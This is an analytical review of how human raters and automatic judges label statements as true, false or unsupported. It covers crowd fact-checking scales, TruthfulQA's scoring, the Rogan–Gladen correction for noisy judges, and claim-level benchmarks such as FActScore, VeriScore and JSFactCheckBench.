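Letting raters decline to answer does not necessarily reveal their doubts. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had language models write sets of four sentences for psychology experiments. The sentences in each set differ only in who performs the action. Eight student researchers rated 120 of these sentences on a four-point scale with an extra option, "Cannot Decide", which they never chose in 960 ratings.

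| Intended label | Person catching a soccer ball on the field | Mean (1 to 4) | "Plausible" | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | Goalie | 1.21 | 93% | 0.922 |
| Somewhat plausible | Referee | 1.89 | 75% | 0.582 |
| Somewhat implausible | Hockey player | 2.58 | 43% | 0.426 |
| Clearly implausible | Ballerina | 3.86 | 4% | 0.917 |

The numbers describe all 30 sentences of each kind, and the last two columns merge the four answers into "plausible" and "implausible".

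Baghel and colleagues take the unused option as confirmation that every sentence could be interpreted. That is probably right, but it doesn't mean the raters were sure. They split 43 to 57 on the "somewhat implausible" sentences. A rater in doubt could choose one of the two "somewhat" answers and record how hard the decision was in a separate question. KNEXT's raters had also rarely chosen "I'm not sure".

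Over all 120 sentences, unweighted kappa was 0.529 and weighted kappa was 0.806, so most disagreements were between neighbouring answers. For each kind of sentence separately, Baghel and colleagues report AC1 because kappa can be low when nearly all answers are the same (the prevalence effect). On the "clearly implausible" sentences, two raters gave the same answer about 92% of the time, yet kappa would be close to zero. The few "plausible" answers were scattered across these 30 sentences, so they don't show which ones might be exceptions.

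### What more raters can do for "implausible"

More raters give a better estimate of how many people would call a statement implausible. If 80% of the public would call it implausible, nine raters have a 74% chance of reaching the 70% majority that Eichel and Schulte im Walde required, and 30 raters have a 94% chance. Average ratings also become more stable. In *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, about 31 people rated the plausibility of each sentence, and the averages from random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.91.

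However, the lowest point on that scale meant "completely nonsensical". Thirty-one raters can establish that a sentence belongs near the bottom, but more raters could not show whether it is false or meaningless, because they were not asked to distinguish the two.

Adding raters also does not remove a mistake that most of them share. Baghel and colleagues combined the verdicts of several language models on the "somewhat implausible" sentences. The best single model got 57% right, but a majority vote among the six best got only 48%, because the models tended to fail on the same sentences. All eleven models tested missed the same five of the 30 sentences. Asking human raters how confident they are may not expose a shared mistake either, because people's confidence in an answer follows how popular it is rather than whether it is correct, according to *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*.

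An accurate estimate of plausibility can still favor the wrong answer. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) collected five ratings for each answer to 250 multiple-choice questions, showing raters one answer at a time. For more than 20% of the questions, the answer rated most plausible was not the one the benchmark counted as correct. Some of the benchmark's answers may be mistaken, but more plausibility ratings would not show which.

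The STRIVE sentences show the difference between "implausible" and "false" especially clearly. Baghel and colleagues told the models to make an event implausible by choosing a person whose role doesn't fit it, but never one who is physically unable to do it. In one sentence written for the "clearly implausible" group, a firefighter fishes for trout from a riverbank. Raters could unanimously find this odd, and it would still be true of some firefighters.

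## Raters tested on statements whose truth was already known

Ratings of statements whose truth is already known can show how often raters are wrong, which extra ratings of "humour requires merger" cannot. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) used politicians' statements on which professional fact-checkers had already published verdicts.

Different workers rated the same statements on scales with 3, 6 and 101 levels, and the researchers compared all the ratings with independent verdicts. The experiment is relevant to the choice of scale, but it can't show how well raters spot a program's mistakes because no machine wrote the statements.

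### Politicians' statements and expert verdicts

The researchers took 120 American statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, 20 for each of its six verdicts from "pants on fire" to "true". One "mostly true" statement was that Florida leads the nation in access to free prekindergarten. Another 60 came from the Australian fact-checking service ABC, with 20 each labelled negative, in-between and positive.

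About 600 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States took part. Each used only one scale, and ten workers rated each statement on each scale, which gave 5,400 ratings. Workers also had to cite a web page for every answer, using a search engine that hid the two fact-checkers' sites. A different fact-checking site was still among the most cited sources, so some workers may have read a professional verdict before giving their own.

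Each worker also rated one obviously true and one obviously false statement. Workers failed the task if they did not rate the false one lower.

| | 3 levels | 6 levels | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 35% | 33% | 25% |
| Gave up | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Failed the checks | 12% | 14% | 22% |

Raters failed the check more often on the longest scale, even though it was easier to pass by chance there. A rater answering at random would rate the false statement lower than the true one about half of the time on 101 levels, but only a third of the time on three levels, because ties are common.

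### More levels made little difference

Agreement among the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.066 and 0.131 for all three scales and both sets of statements. Alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15 when Roitero and colleagues converted the longer scales into shorter ones, so disagreements between neighbouring levels do not fully explain the low agreement.

Scores on different scales also matched poorly, with correlations of about 0.55 to 0.6 for PolitiFact and 0.35 to 0.5 for ABC. The researchers took this as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales, but noise alone may explain the low correlations. If one rating has a reliability of 0.066 to 0.131, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.41 to 0.60, and two such averages would correlate at about that level even if the scales were identical. If a single rating has a reliability of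 0.1, the average would need 36 raters per statement to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Agreement with the experts was also similar on all three scales. Average ratings tended to rise with the expert verdict, but workers hardly distinguished "pants on fire" from "false". The difference between neighbouring PolitiFact verdicts was never statistically significant, and even the difference between "pants on fire" and "true" was significant in only four of six tests. On the ABC statements, the difference between negative and positive was significant in every test.

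These results give no reason to offer raters 101 levels. On that scale, 23% of the answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, which suggests that many workers did not use the finer levels. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) describes a related experiment in which workers preferred scales with fewer levels.

The way the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the number of levels. The mean followed the expert verdicts better than the median did, even though the median is the usual choice for an ordinal scale. Roitero and colleagues give an example that helps to explain why. Suppose ten workers use the six-level scale, coded from 0 ("lie") to 5 ("true"). Four answers of "lie" and six of "false" have a median of 1, as do six answers of "false" and four of "true", but the means are 0.6 and 2.6.

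### Merging six verdicts into two

The researchers then merged PolitiFact's three lowest verdicts into one group and its three highest into another. The crowd's averages for the two groups differed significantly on every scale. When they used three groups, the lowest and highest still differed clearly, but neighbouring groups differed in only 8 of 24 tests. Roitero and colleagues conclude that the crowd can tell true statements from false ones "with good accuracy".

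Much of this improvement probably comes from the larger groups. The two merged groups are three levels apart on average. Before merging, with 20 statements per verdict, a gap of three levels was significant in only 4 of 18 tests. After merging, each group had 60 statements, which makes the same gap much easier to detect. A significant difference between two averages doesn't show how many individual statements the crowd got wrong.

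The paper does not report the true-positive rate (the share of true statements that raters mark true) or the true-negative rate (the share of false statements that they mark false), but other researchers could calculate both from the individual ratings, which are public. Those ratings leaned towards the true end of all three scales, although half of the PolitiFact statements had one of the three lowest verdicts. When the researchers took the most common answer instead of the mean, the errors were mostly false statements that the crowd had rated too high. A team that counts votes this way could therefore have a high true-positive rate and a much lower true-negative rate, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

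### How TruthfulQA turned 13 labels into a score

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) judged language models' answers to 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model was truthful on 58% of them. The models are long out of date, but the scoring shows how much a "percentage true" can depend on how one scores answers that are neither plainly true nor plainly false.

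The researchers gave each answer one of 13 labels. Each label had a fixed score, and an answer counted as true if it scored at least 0.5. These are some of the labels:

| Label | Example | Score | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true | A smashed mirror shatters into a million pieces | 0.9 | True |
| Unknown | "I have no comment" | 1.0 | True |
| No truth value | "No", when asked why veins appear blue | 0.5 | True |
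| Contradiction | Yes, wash the chicken, but you should not wash it | 0.49 | False |
| Sometimes true | A black cat will run away if you cross its path | 0.2 | False |
| False | A smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck | 0.0 | False |

"Sometimes true" counts as false here, but the NegatER study did not include statements with that label in its "never true" total.

The cut-off greatly affected some models' results. GPT-3 with instructions to be careful and the smallest UnifiedQA model were both truthful on 58% of questions, but their average scores before the cut-off were 0.59 and 0.41. If UnifiedQA's answers all scored 0, 0.5 or 1, about a third must have scored 0.5, and a cut-off just above 0.5 would have lowered its result to about 24%.

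Non-answers also raised the percentage. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always replied "no comment" would score 100%. They therefore rated separately whether each answer was informative. Only 21% of the careful GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative.

The researchers labelled the models' answers themselves, without seeing which model had written each one. About 80% of the answers closely matched a sourced reference answer. To check the reference answers, they showed an outside person one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions, and this person chose the false one 7% of the time. They also asked someone else to answer 250 questions and marked 6% of the replies false. They estimated that informed people would dispute 2% to 6% of their evaluations. Neither check included a second person's labels for the models'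 answers, so there is no direct measure of how consistently people would apply the 13 labels.

They also trained a version of GPT-3 to predict their true-or-false verdicts. It was right on 89.5% of the human participant's answers. Since 94% of those answers were true, labeling every answer true would have been more accurate.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss errors. They had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound uncertain or authoritative. Crowd workers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

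| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

These figures exclude responses in which the model refused to answer. The last column is roughly an upper limit on what the crowd caught, because some of the responses it marked may have been correct. For authoritative responses, the crowd's true-negative rate may therefore have been 9% or less.

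The researchers' sample was small: their percentages are consistent with about 48 uncertain responses and 57 authoritative ones. Their 24.6% for authoritative responses therefore has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the crowd's 2.2% is far below that range. For uncertain responses, the crowd's 7.1% is within the margin of error of the researchers' figure, so the crowd may have missed few errors there. The crowd's shortfall was about 17 points larger for authoritative responses than for uncertain ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

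Besides differing in tone, the uncertain responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which left raters less to check. Raters also had trouble judging facts separately from general quality. When Hosking and colleagues paired a response with the wrong request, raters marked more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

In a different experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) controlled tone more tightly by changing only words such as "perhaps" and "definitely" in a model's written reasoning about moral scenarios. Each of 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared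 with a neutral one, after adjustment for the type of error and other factors.

But these percentages seem to include reasoning that had no error, because their average is 46%, close to the 48% average for flawed and flawless reasoning together and well below the 58% for flawed reasoning alone. A confident tone may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real errors. The harm was in any case smaller than in the 2023 study. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) gives similar evidence, although it concerns reliance on answers rather than failure to find errors in them.

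### Calculating a rater's error rates from known items

Park and colleagues had inserted the errors themselves, so their results also give error rates for the participants.

| Fault in the reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Participants found nothing wrong in 84.5% of the flawless reasoning, which is the true-positive rate if "sound" is treated as "true". The true-negative rate is 39%, 69% or 66%, depending on the fault.

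A team can measure the accuracy of ordinary truth ratings by mixing in unmarked statements already known to be true or false. Suppose raters correctly label 95 of 100 true statements and 60 of 100 false ones. The 60% accuracy on false statements has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With only 20 false statements, the margin would be about 21 points.

Checking only the statements that raters passed as true does not give the true-positive or true-negative rate. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports that crowd workers found errors in 71.1% of 2,561 machine-written summaries in a collection called DeFacto. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that had passed as consistent and found errors in 128, or 26%. That is the share of passed summaries that were flawed,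 not the share of flawed summaries that the workers missed. Out of every 1,000 summaries, the workers marked 711 flawed and passed 289, of which about 74 were flawed. If all 711 really were flawed, the workers caught 711 of 785 flawed summaries, a true-negative rate of 91%. If some were not, the rate was lower.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A team that knows its raters' error rates can estimate how many statements are really true, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by counting the two ways in which a statement can get the label "true". Let θ be the share of statements that are true, p the share that raters mark true, and TPR and TNR the true-positive and true-negative rates. Then

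p = TPR · θ + (1 − TNR) · (1 − θ)

The first part comes from true statements that raters accept, and the second from false statements that they wrongly accept. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose raters mark 80% of a program's statements true, and they accept 95% of true statements (the true-positive rate) and reject 60% of false ones (the true-negative rate). The estimated share of statements that are true is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 statements, about 727 would then be true. Raters would accept 691 of these and 109 of the 273 false ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% they marked true.

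The estimate is less precise than the raw percentage, because the two rates are themselves estimates. With n rated statements, m₁ known truths and m₀ known falsehoods, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

With 1,000 rated statements, plus 100 known to be true and 100 known to be false, the margin of error is about 9 points, compared with 2.5 points for the raw 80%.

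If the 80% comes from majority votes among three raters, the error rates must also be those of the majority vote, not of a single rater. If the three raters err independently, and each correctly labels 95% of true statements and 60% of false ones, their majority vote is correct for about 99% of true statements and 65% of false ones, and the estimate becomes 70%.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that raters are as accurate on the real statements as on the known ones. This assumption fails when the known statements are obviously true or false. Roitero and colleagues report that 44% of ratings on the three-level scale put their obviously false statement at the bottom and 45% put the obviously true one at the top. They call this a large majority, which makes sense if both figures are shares of the ratings for the two statements combined. In that case, about 88% of the ratings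 of the false statement were at the bottom. It would be unreasonable to expect workers to catch 88% of politicians' false claims, especially as the researchers used the same two statements to screen the workers.

In the example with 80% marked true, the result changes sharply with the true-negative rate:

| True-negative rate on the real statements | Share really true |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 73% |
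| 0.40 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 0% |

If raters catch 60% of the false test items but only 40% of the program's own falsehoods, the team will report 73% when the real figure is 57%. In the last row, every statement is false, and raters accept 80% of them.

A realistic mix of errors matters as much as their difficulty. If people judged a model's reasoning with the error rates that Park and colleagues found, and accepted 60% of it, the corrected estimate of how much was sound would depend on which faults were common. The estimate would be 43% if the three faults were equally common, but 17% if 80% of the flawed pieces had a missing step and the rest were split evenly between the other two faults. Missing steps were the most common fault when the researchers examined models' own reasoning.

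Tone causes the same difficulty. If raters miss as many confidently stated errors as Hosking and colleagues found, rates measured on cautious answers would overstate how well raters judge a model that writes confidently.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when raters barely do better than chance. The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is then close to zero. With rates of 0.60 and 0.45, it is 0.05, so a one-point change in the raw percentage moves the estimate by 20 points. If the two rates add up to less than 1, the raters are worse than guessing, a case that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) rules out by assumption.

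### Corrections applied to model judges

Recent uses of the formula mostly involve language models that grade other models' output. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the same answers, measured its error rates on 10% of the comparisons and corrected its results on the rest. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the right value at least 95% of the time, but they were wide, extending about 9 to 13 percentage points on either side.

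The "right value" here was what people preferred. A correction can only be as good as the labels on the known items, so if those labels record preferences, the corrected figure is also an estimate of preference.

Lee and colleagues also show that the known items need not contain the same share of true statements as the real ones. In a simulation, they varied the share among the known items from 25% to 75% while the real share stayed at 50%, and the correction remained unbiased, unlike some rival methods. But the simulated judge had the same error rates on both sets, an assumption that fails when the test items are easier than the real ones.

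Rare events are difficult to measure even with an accurate judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it wrongly called about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar. Whenever it labeled a smaller share of pairs similar than this, the researchers set the corrected share to zero. Because the 3.2% threshold is based on three mistakes, the correction could easily reduce a real but small share to zero.

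In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge found no defects in a batch of conversations handled by AI agents, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge finds no defects, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates. The study also measured the share of defect patterns the judge caught, about one in five, but the formula needs the share of individual defective turns it caught.

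The safest known items are a random sample of the real statements, checked against reliable sources. But a team with such a sample can estimate the true share without raters. In the earlier example, checking 200 of the program's statements would give 73% with a margin of about 6 points, narrower than the 9 points from using 200 known items to correct 1,000 ratings. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven model judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected result to beat using the human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction is also more worthwhile when a team can reuse one set of known items for many evaluations, if the error rates stay the same.

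## Claims from language-model answers: supported, refuted or not verifiable (2023–2026)

The claims in a language model's answer almost never come with a fact-checker's verdict, unlike politicians' statements, which often do. One answer can also contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single label for the whole answer doesn't show which claims are true. Since 2023, researchers have usually split each answer into short claims and checked each one against a source. In most of this work, they label each claim either "supported" or "not supported", and readers can easily mistake "not supported" for "false".

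### Splitting an answer into claims (FActScore)

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the approach in *FActScore* (2023). They had language models write biographies. The researchers split each biography into "atomic facts", which are short statements, true or false, that each contain a single piece of information. They then asked people to mark every atomic fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant.

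The score of an answer y is the share of its atomic facts that the chosen source supports:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) · Σₐ 1[a is supported by C]

Here A is the set of atomic facts in the answer, C is the source, and the bracket equals 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's score is the average of f over the questions it answers. Min and colleagues report a score of 58% for ChatGPT.

The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by refusing hard questions or writing less. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained a model that averaged 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. That model had the highest precision of any they tested.

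*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact counts equally, and pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The second assumption causes trouble in practice. Amatya and colleagues found an answer about a garden designer that consisted of a disclaimer that the model had no information about him, followed by general statements that garden designers design and plan gardens. The checking program accepted the general statements as supported claims. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims.

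Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimates the score with an error below 2%. The individual labels can be much less accurate than the score, because opposite mistakes cancel out. If a program wrongly accepts 100 of 1,000 claims and wrongly rejects another 100, its score is exactly right even though a fifth of its labels are wrong.

### Why "not supported" is weaker than "false"

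Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868, won two Nobel Prizes, enjoyed cycling and disliked pickled herring." The source is a short encyclopedia entry that gives her birthplace, her birth year (1867) and her two prizes.

| Claim | What the entry contains | Label | Is the claim false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | The same birthplace | Supported | No |
| Curie was born in 1868 | The year 1867 | Not supported | Yes |
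| Curie won two Nobel Prizes | Both prizes | Supported | No |
| Curie enjoyed cycling | Nothing on the subject | Not supported | No, she spent her honeymoon on a bicycle tour |
| Curie disliked pickled herring | Nothing on the subject | Not supported | Probably nobody knows |

Two of the sentence's five claims are supported, so it scores 40%. Of the other three, one is false, one is true and one may be impossible to settle. The cycling claim would probably count as supported if the biography were longer, even though the facts about Curie would be the same.

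Some instructions require raters to ignore what they know. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), annotators checked claims against a set of news articles. If the articles did not mention the capital of the United States, annotators had to mark "the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." as having insufficient evidence. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model kept to its sources, but it means the label cannot be used to identify false claims.

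The share of claims rated as supported can depend heavily on the source used to check them. Amatya and colleagues checked the claims in their models' biographies against web search results, then checked the same claims against the subject's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision, the share of its claims that were supported, fell from 35% to 14%. Anyone who read "not supported" as "false" would conclude that the share of false claims had risen from 65% to 86%.

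Two careful checkers can also disagree because they use different sources. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues presented SAFE, a program that runs Google searches for each claim. They compared its labels with those of crowd workers and re-examined a sample of the claims on which the two differed. If a worker finds no support for a claim in one article and a program finds support elsewhere on the web, both labels may be correct for the sources used.

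Re-examining the claims on which a program and the crowd disagree shows which is right more often in those cases, but it can't reveal mistakes that both make. Suppose they give the same label to 800 of 1,000 claims, and both are wrong about 60 of those. A review of the other 200 would find none of the 60. You couldn't calculate a true-negative rate from that review alone, because the count of false claims would leave out those that both accepted.

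*FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with the original's, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The lower correlation would be expected if "not supported" depends partly on what a search fails to find. As with KNEXT's raters, one version could still give much higher counts than the other despite a high correlation.

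### 300 claims checked by two people

Amatya and colleagues retrained a language model with five published methods for making models more factual, and found almost no significant improvement over the original model. They scored the long answers with VeriScore, a 2024 program that extracts claims it classifies as verifiable and compares each with ten web search results. A second program labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. Because their conclusions depended on the programs' labels, two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing those labels.

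For each claim, they saw the question, the surrounding sentences, up to ten web results and, for biographies, passages from Wikipedia. They had three options for support:

- "Supported" if the evidence states or clearly implies every part of the claim.
- "Not supported" if the evidence contradicts any part.
- "Cannot tell from evidence" in other cases, including when the evidence covers only part of the claim or conflicts.

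These options separate contradicted claims from undecided ones. But Amatya and colleagues then counted "cannot tell" as unsupported, because VeriScore has only two labels. A claim could therefore be confirmed as "unsupported" without anyone having found evidence against it.

| Comparison | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators, on web support | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' shared verdict | 84% | 0.65 |
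| The two annotators, on relevance | 84% | 0.54 |
| The relevance program and the annotators' shared verdict | 86% | 0.62 |
| The two annotators, on Wikipedia support | 82% | 0.64 |
| The Wikipedia check and the annotators' shared verdict | 78% | 0.50 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. It gave the same label as one annotator 80% of the time and the other 75%, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.49. The second row shows higher agreement for VeriScore, but it leaves out every claim on which the annotators differed, and those were probably the hardest.

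#### Accepted and rejected claims

When the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore: supported | 118 | 4 | 122 |
| VeriScore: unsupported | 28 | 53 | 81 |
| Total | 146 | 57 | 203 |

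Of the claims that VeriScore rejected, 65% were unsupported by the evidence and about a third were supported. The 65% is a negative predictive value, with "unsupported" in place of "false". That row has only 81 claims, so the margin of error on the 65% is about 10 percentage points.

The 65% also leaves out many rejected claims. One annotator gave no support label to 39 of the 300 claims, and the two disagreed on another 58. Both considered 24 of the 300 not to be claims. VeriScore's rejections were wrong more often than its acceptances, and they were also harder for people to judge. If the sample contained about 150 claims with each VeriScore label, as its design suggests, the annotators agreed on a verdict for 81% of the accepted claims and only 54% of the rejected ones.

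#### Why these are not overall rates

Amatya and colleagues chose the 300 claims so that about a quarter fell into each combination of "supported" or "unsupported" with "relevant" or "irrelevant". This gives enough claims of each kind to study, but the mix differs from that in real answers. The 84% agreement, the kappa of 0.65 and the true-negative rate would all change with a different mix.

VeriScore accepted about 43% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies and 68% of those in its answers to more general questions. We can apply the 97% and 65% to these shares:

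| | Audit sample | Biographies | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepts | 60% | 43% | 68% |
| Annotators would accept | 72% | 62% | 77% |
| Agreement | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| Share of unsupported claims that VeriScore rejects | 93% | 97% | 91% |

This calculation assumes that VeriScore's labels are equally reliable for both kinds of question and for relevant and irrelevant claims. This may well be wrong, since the sample contained far more irrelevant claims than real answers do. The estimates still illustrate why Amatya and colleagues think VeriScore, if anything, understates precision. In the biographies, about 20 of every 100 claims would be supported claims that VeriScore had rejected.

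The last row resembles a true-negative rate, and its values are high because VeriScore readily rejects claims and rarely accepts one that the evidence doesn't support. But the row measures how well VeriScore recognises missing support, which is different from recognising false claims. If a web page repeated a false claim, both the program and the annotators would count it as supported, so the calculation would exclude it.

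#### "Irrelevant" as the answer when unsure

The annotators could say they were unsure whether a claim was supported, but if they were unsure whether it was relevant, they had to choose "irrelevant". This rule should increase the number of "irrelevant" labels and make them more likely to confirm the program's removals.

Even so, they confirmed only 55% of the claims that the relevance program removed, compared with 99% of those it kept. Without the rule, the 55% would probably have been lower. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of long answers by 4 to 15 percentage points, and Amatya and colleagues call these drops an upper bound for the same reason. A separate "not sure" option would have shown how many of the "irrelevant" labels came from doubt.

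### 1,913 claims with a separate label for "refuted"

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) distinguished contradicted claims from those that nobody could settle. Their Japanese benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, is based on 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on social media. Eleven language models wrote a total of 170 answers, two for each question, and one of the models also split all the answers into claims.

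Three professional annotators judged every claim from scratch, with a date attached because many answers change over time. The final set has 1,913 claims:

| Label | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% | Nobody has announced a decision to abolish a certain gift-tax exemption in 2024 |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% | Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee |
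| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% | The baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 |
| Unevaluable | 175 | 9.1% | The government should be more transparent |

The last two examples come from the annotators' guidelines. "Unevaluable" covers value judgements, hypothetical statements, a model's remarks about itself, and vague comparisons such as "a large budget" with no figure. Raters in a study whose only label for bad claims was "false" might have labelled these false too.

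If the benchmark had used only "supported" and "not supported", the second label would have covered at least the 809 refuted and undecided claims. Annotators found evidence against only 250 of these (31%). Some of the other 559 are surely false too, but the labels don't show how many.

#### What the annotators could find

For each claim, a language model wrote one search query. Niwa and colleagues kept up to ten results from 1,397 approved domains, including government, university, company and newspaper sites. They left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might reveal the verdict, and all PDF files, which would have taken too long to read.

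Only two claims had no page to inspect, so "not enough information" nearly always means annotators had looked at pages and not found an answer. But they opened the pages in a fixed order and stopped once they could decide. All three annotators used the same search results, so a poor query or a missing PDF would mislead them all in the same way.

Claims that something did not happen followed a different rule. The guidelines give the example of a claim that Japan's weather agency had made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. If none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, annotators marked the claim "supported", with no evidence link. Had a model claimed that the agency did make the announcement, the same pages would normally have led to "not enough information". The rule is practical because agencies rarely list what they have not announced, but it treats an event as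 not having happened if ten web pages don't mention it.

#### How one annotator can outvote two

Niwa and colleagues gave "supported" and "refuted" precedence over "not enough information" instead of taking a simple majority, because an annotator who chose either of those labels normally had to quote a passage. A majority decided between "supported" and "refuted". They labelled a claim "unevaluable" only if all three annotators chose that label.

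| Labels from the three annotators | Final label |
|---|---|
| Refuted, not enough information, not enough information | Refuted |
| Supported, supported, refuted | Supported |
| Supported, unevaluable, unevaluable | Supported |
| Unevaluable, unevaluable, unevaluable | Unevaluable |

These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels. Two further annotators discussed the rest.

The first row makes sense if annotators disagree because some of them missed the evidence, since one person who found the decisive passage should outweigh two who didn't. If three annotators search a page independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing the passage, at least one will notice it 88% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 50% of the time.

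The same rule is risky if disagreement comes from misreading. Suppose no page settles a claim, but each annotator has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that one does. At least one of the three will make this mistake 14% of the time, and the claim will usually get a firm label it should not have. Under a majority rule, at least two would have to make the mistake, which would happen less than 1% of the time.

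#### Why 94% agreement does not test the search

Two new annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, using the same passage as the original judgement. All three labels matched for 94% of the claims (95% interval about 84% to 98%).

This check is useful because two fresh readers would probably notice if an annotator had misunderstood a passage, an error that the precedence rule would let through. But the readers did not have to find the passage and did not see the other pages, so they could not discover that a better source contradicted it. They also could not discover that a different query would have settled a claim marked "not enough information", which had no quoted passage to show them.

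Metropolitansky and Larson's study gives some idea of how much a wider search can matter. Their hired annotators had nine or ten articles for each claim, while one of the researchers could consult all 1,479. For 13% of the 560 claims, the smaller set was not enough to decide whether they were faithful to the sources. Annotators who saw only that set could have agreed perfectly on "insufficient evidence" for those claims.

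Niwa and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested six language models. When the models were given the decisive passage, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each label equal weight. When they had to find the relevant text among up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. The weakest model's score fell by 0.23, while the two commercial models' scores fell by 0.07 or less. Supplying the passage made the models look more alike than they were, and the same could happen with people.

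#### The true-negative rate that these labels permit

With 250 refuted claims, a researcher can calculate a true-negative rate for any program or group of raters that did not help produce the labels. This rate is the share of the 250 claims that the program or group judges false.

The researcher has to decide how to count "not enough information". Suppose a program labels 250 refuted claims, 150 as "refuted", 60 as "not enough information" and 40 as "supported". It labelled 60% of them "refuted" and 84% something other than "supported". A program that answered "not enough information" every time would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, so only the first shows whether a program can identify false claims.

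The rate covers only false claims that someone could refute with approved web pages on the day of the search, so it leaves out any false claims among the 559 undecided ones. For example, a program that catches 200 of the 250 refuted claims has a measured rate of 80%. If 150 of the undecided claims are also false and it catches 30 of them, its rate for all false claims is 230 out of 400, or 58%. Claims that are hard to refute are likely to be harder for the program too, so the measured rate will usually overestimate the rate for all false claims.

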